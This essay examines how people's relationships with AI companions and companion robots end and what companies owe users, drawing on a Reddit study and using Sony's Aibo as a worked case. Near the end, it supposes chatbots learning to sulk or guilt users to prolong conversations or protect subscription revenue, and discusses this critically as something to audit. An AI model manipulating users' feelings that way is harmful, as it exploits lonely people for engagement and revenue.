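In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues did the most detailed work on how relationships with AI end. They collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums, but only about 308,000 of the posts still had usable text. A language model picked out roughly 87,000 that might concern an ending, whether through an update, a ban, a shutdown or the user's own decision. The researchers then analysed about 800 posts by hand, and stopped when two further batches revealed nothing new.

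Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. They described it as trapped behind a safety filter or tried to move its "essence" to another service. Their belief that the real companion was still in there helps explain why some kept trying to repair it.

From these posts and from research on grief, the team drew four principles:

1. Provide closure, so that the user knows whether the relationship is over.
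2. Help the user move on as well as mourn.
3. Treat role-play as practice for human relationships.
4. Steer the user towards other people.

Mock-up screens illustrate the principles. The companion is a cloud, because people expect clouds to disperse. When a user overcomes social anxiety and contacts a friend, the app suggests that it may be time to finish. The cloud can also propose an ending. Other screens list the user's social successes and help them write to somebody they haven't spoken to for a while.

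Nobody has tested these designs, and the evidence for the first principle is weaker than it looks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues write that people who ended the relationship themselves found more closure, but their summary table lists "stuck in the loop" as a common response among those people too. People who chose to leave may also have been readier to do so, and a scripted farewell might not give the same relief to someone who wanted to stay. An app that proposes a break-up just after its user makes a friend could also seem to punish the user for it.

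Their practical advice to companies is better. Before a major update, a company should assess how users are likely to experience it. It should introduce the change gradually, perhaps by running the old and new models side by side, and let users export their records in an open format. Replika and OpenAI both restored an older version after users protested, so running two versions for a while is possible.

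The team also suggests "sunset modes", in which the companion tells the user about a coming change. This could be kind, but a chatbot that reminds the user every evening how many days it has left would be making the sort of appeal it shouldn't make at goodbye. A plain message from the company, with a date and a list of options, seems safer.

#### Notice, servers, parts, code and memories

Advance notice of a shutdown is the least burdensome duty, and it suits every product that needs a server. It gives families time to prepare a child and adults time to save conversations or say goodbye. A company close to bankruptcy may not know its closing date far ahead, which is another reason to settle the shutdown plan before the first sale.

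A mode that works without the maker's servers suits robots best. Yang and colleagues suggest three levels: full functions online, fewer functions on a home network, and basic play and conversation with no connection. For a robot dog, the basic functions would include much of what people like about it. Such a mode is harder to provide for a chatbot, because a large language model may not run on the user's phone, and a smaller model might sound unfamiliar.

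Access to parts matters only for companions with physical bodies. The repair company A-Fun started without spare parts or design drawings. A maker that has stopped repairing a robot has little reason to withhold the drawings from others who are willing to repair it.

Releasing a robot's code could keep it working after its maker has closed, but the company may not own all of the code, and old software can have security holes. An escrow agent could hold the code and release it only if the service closed. Most parents couldn't run a server themselves, as OpenMoxie's users discovered, so the code would mainly help a repair company or volunteers who could run one for them.

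Exporting memories helps people who want a keepsake or a fresh start elsewhere, but it can also keep a painful cycle going. One user described on Reddit how they repeatedly loaded saved conversations into new chatbots, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". This risk is a reason to offer help along with the file, but not to withhold it, because the conversations are the user's own history and most people can decide for themselves whether to reread them.

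### Objections

#### Paternalism and lost comfort

Adults may reasonably resent being told whom or what to love. One Reddit user said that talking to a companion had helped them realise they were transgender, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite the case as a warning against paternalism. The researchers also concede that steering people towards human company assumes they have someone to turn to. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no overall effect on people's relationships over 21 days, so it is poor support for protecting the average adult from chatbots.

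The objection is strong against bans on affection and against apps that decide when a relationship should end, but weak against the limits supported here, because nearly all of them restrict the company. The owner is still free to love the robot, talk to it all evening and pay for it.

Lonely people would lose little comfort under these rules, because they would keep a warm companion and gain some protection against losing it suddenly. The main risk is higher prices, since a company that must fund its own closure will pass on the cost. But the maker of a $120 robot cat that needs no server would owe buyers very little, so the rules wouldn't price out the poorest owners.

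#### Telling charm from manipulation

A puppyish face and a guilt trip both influence people through their feelings, and no definition will separate charm from manipulation in every case. Regulators can get further by asking what triggers the behaviour. For example, a robot dog might whimper because it is alone, which imitates a real dog, or because the owner's subscription is about to expire, which serves the company's revenue. An inspector could check the trigger in the software without deciding how cute a whimper is allowed to be.

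That test fails when nobody wrote the trigger. A company might train a chatbot to keep conversations going, and the chatbot might learn to sulk without any programmer intending it. An inspector should then ask what the company trained the system to maximise, and test how the system behaves. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of how chatbots respond to goodbyes shows how to run such a test.

### What would change for the 2018 Aibo?

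Sony could keep almost everything that makes the current Aibo lovable, including its round head, its whimper and its habit of having favourite people.

| | What Sony already does | What it would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to feel | Sells a robot that makes no claims in words | Stop advertising its "love" as if it were real |
| Appeals | Lets the robot whimper when alone | Promise never to link a whimper to a payment |
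| Charging | Sells cloud plans | Guarantee notice of price rises and a period of grace for lapsed plans |
| Hospitals and care homes | Places donated robots there | Ask for a plan to introduce the robot and, if need be, remove it |
| Repairs | Keeps essential parts for seven years after production ends | Then release drawings to independent repairers |
| Cloud service | Says it will continue after sales end | Give a minimum end date and provide an offline mode |
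| Memories | Backs them up, and wipes them before rehoming a robot | Let owners export and restore them |

Aibo's advertising would need only small changes. Sony writes in the manual that the robot's 22 joints let it "express how it feels", which most adults will read as a figure of speech. The 2017 promise of a robot that "shows its love" is harder to excuse, because Sony used it to sell the product. The whimper needs no general restriction. Sony tells owners that Aibo may grow "clingy or wild" depending on how they raise it, so owners already have some influence over how it behaves. A quiet setting would be useful on a children's ward.

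The cloud service matters far more. Sony has promised to continue its basic and premium plans but gave no end date, and now that the robot has sold out, the number of subscribers can only fall. An obvious minimum would be to keep the service running for as long as Sony keeps parts, since repairing a robot would make little sense after its servers had closed.

Sony should be able to provide an offline mode, since the first Aibo kept its software and memories on a memory stick in its body. The current model does more, so it might lose some functions offline. Sony could at least say now which functions would remain, and let the robot keep its existing personality, even if that personality could no longer develop.

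Owners would need two kinds of export file. An album of photographs would be enough for an owner who wants a keepsake. An owner whose robot breaks would need the data that makes a replacement behave like the old one, in a form another Aibo can load. Owners who give their robot to a hospital could then pass on its tricks and habits, while Sony deleted the photographs and the map of their home.
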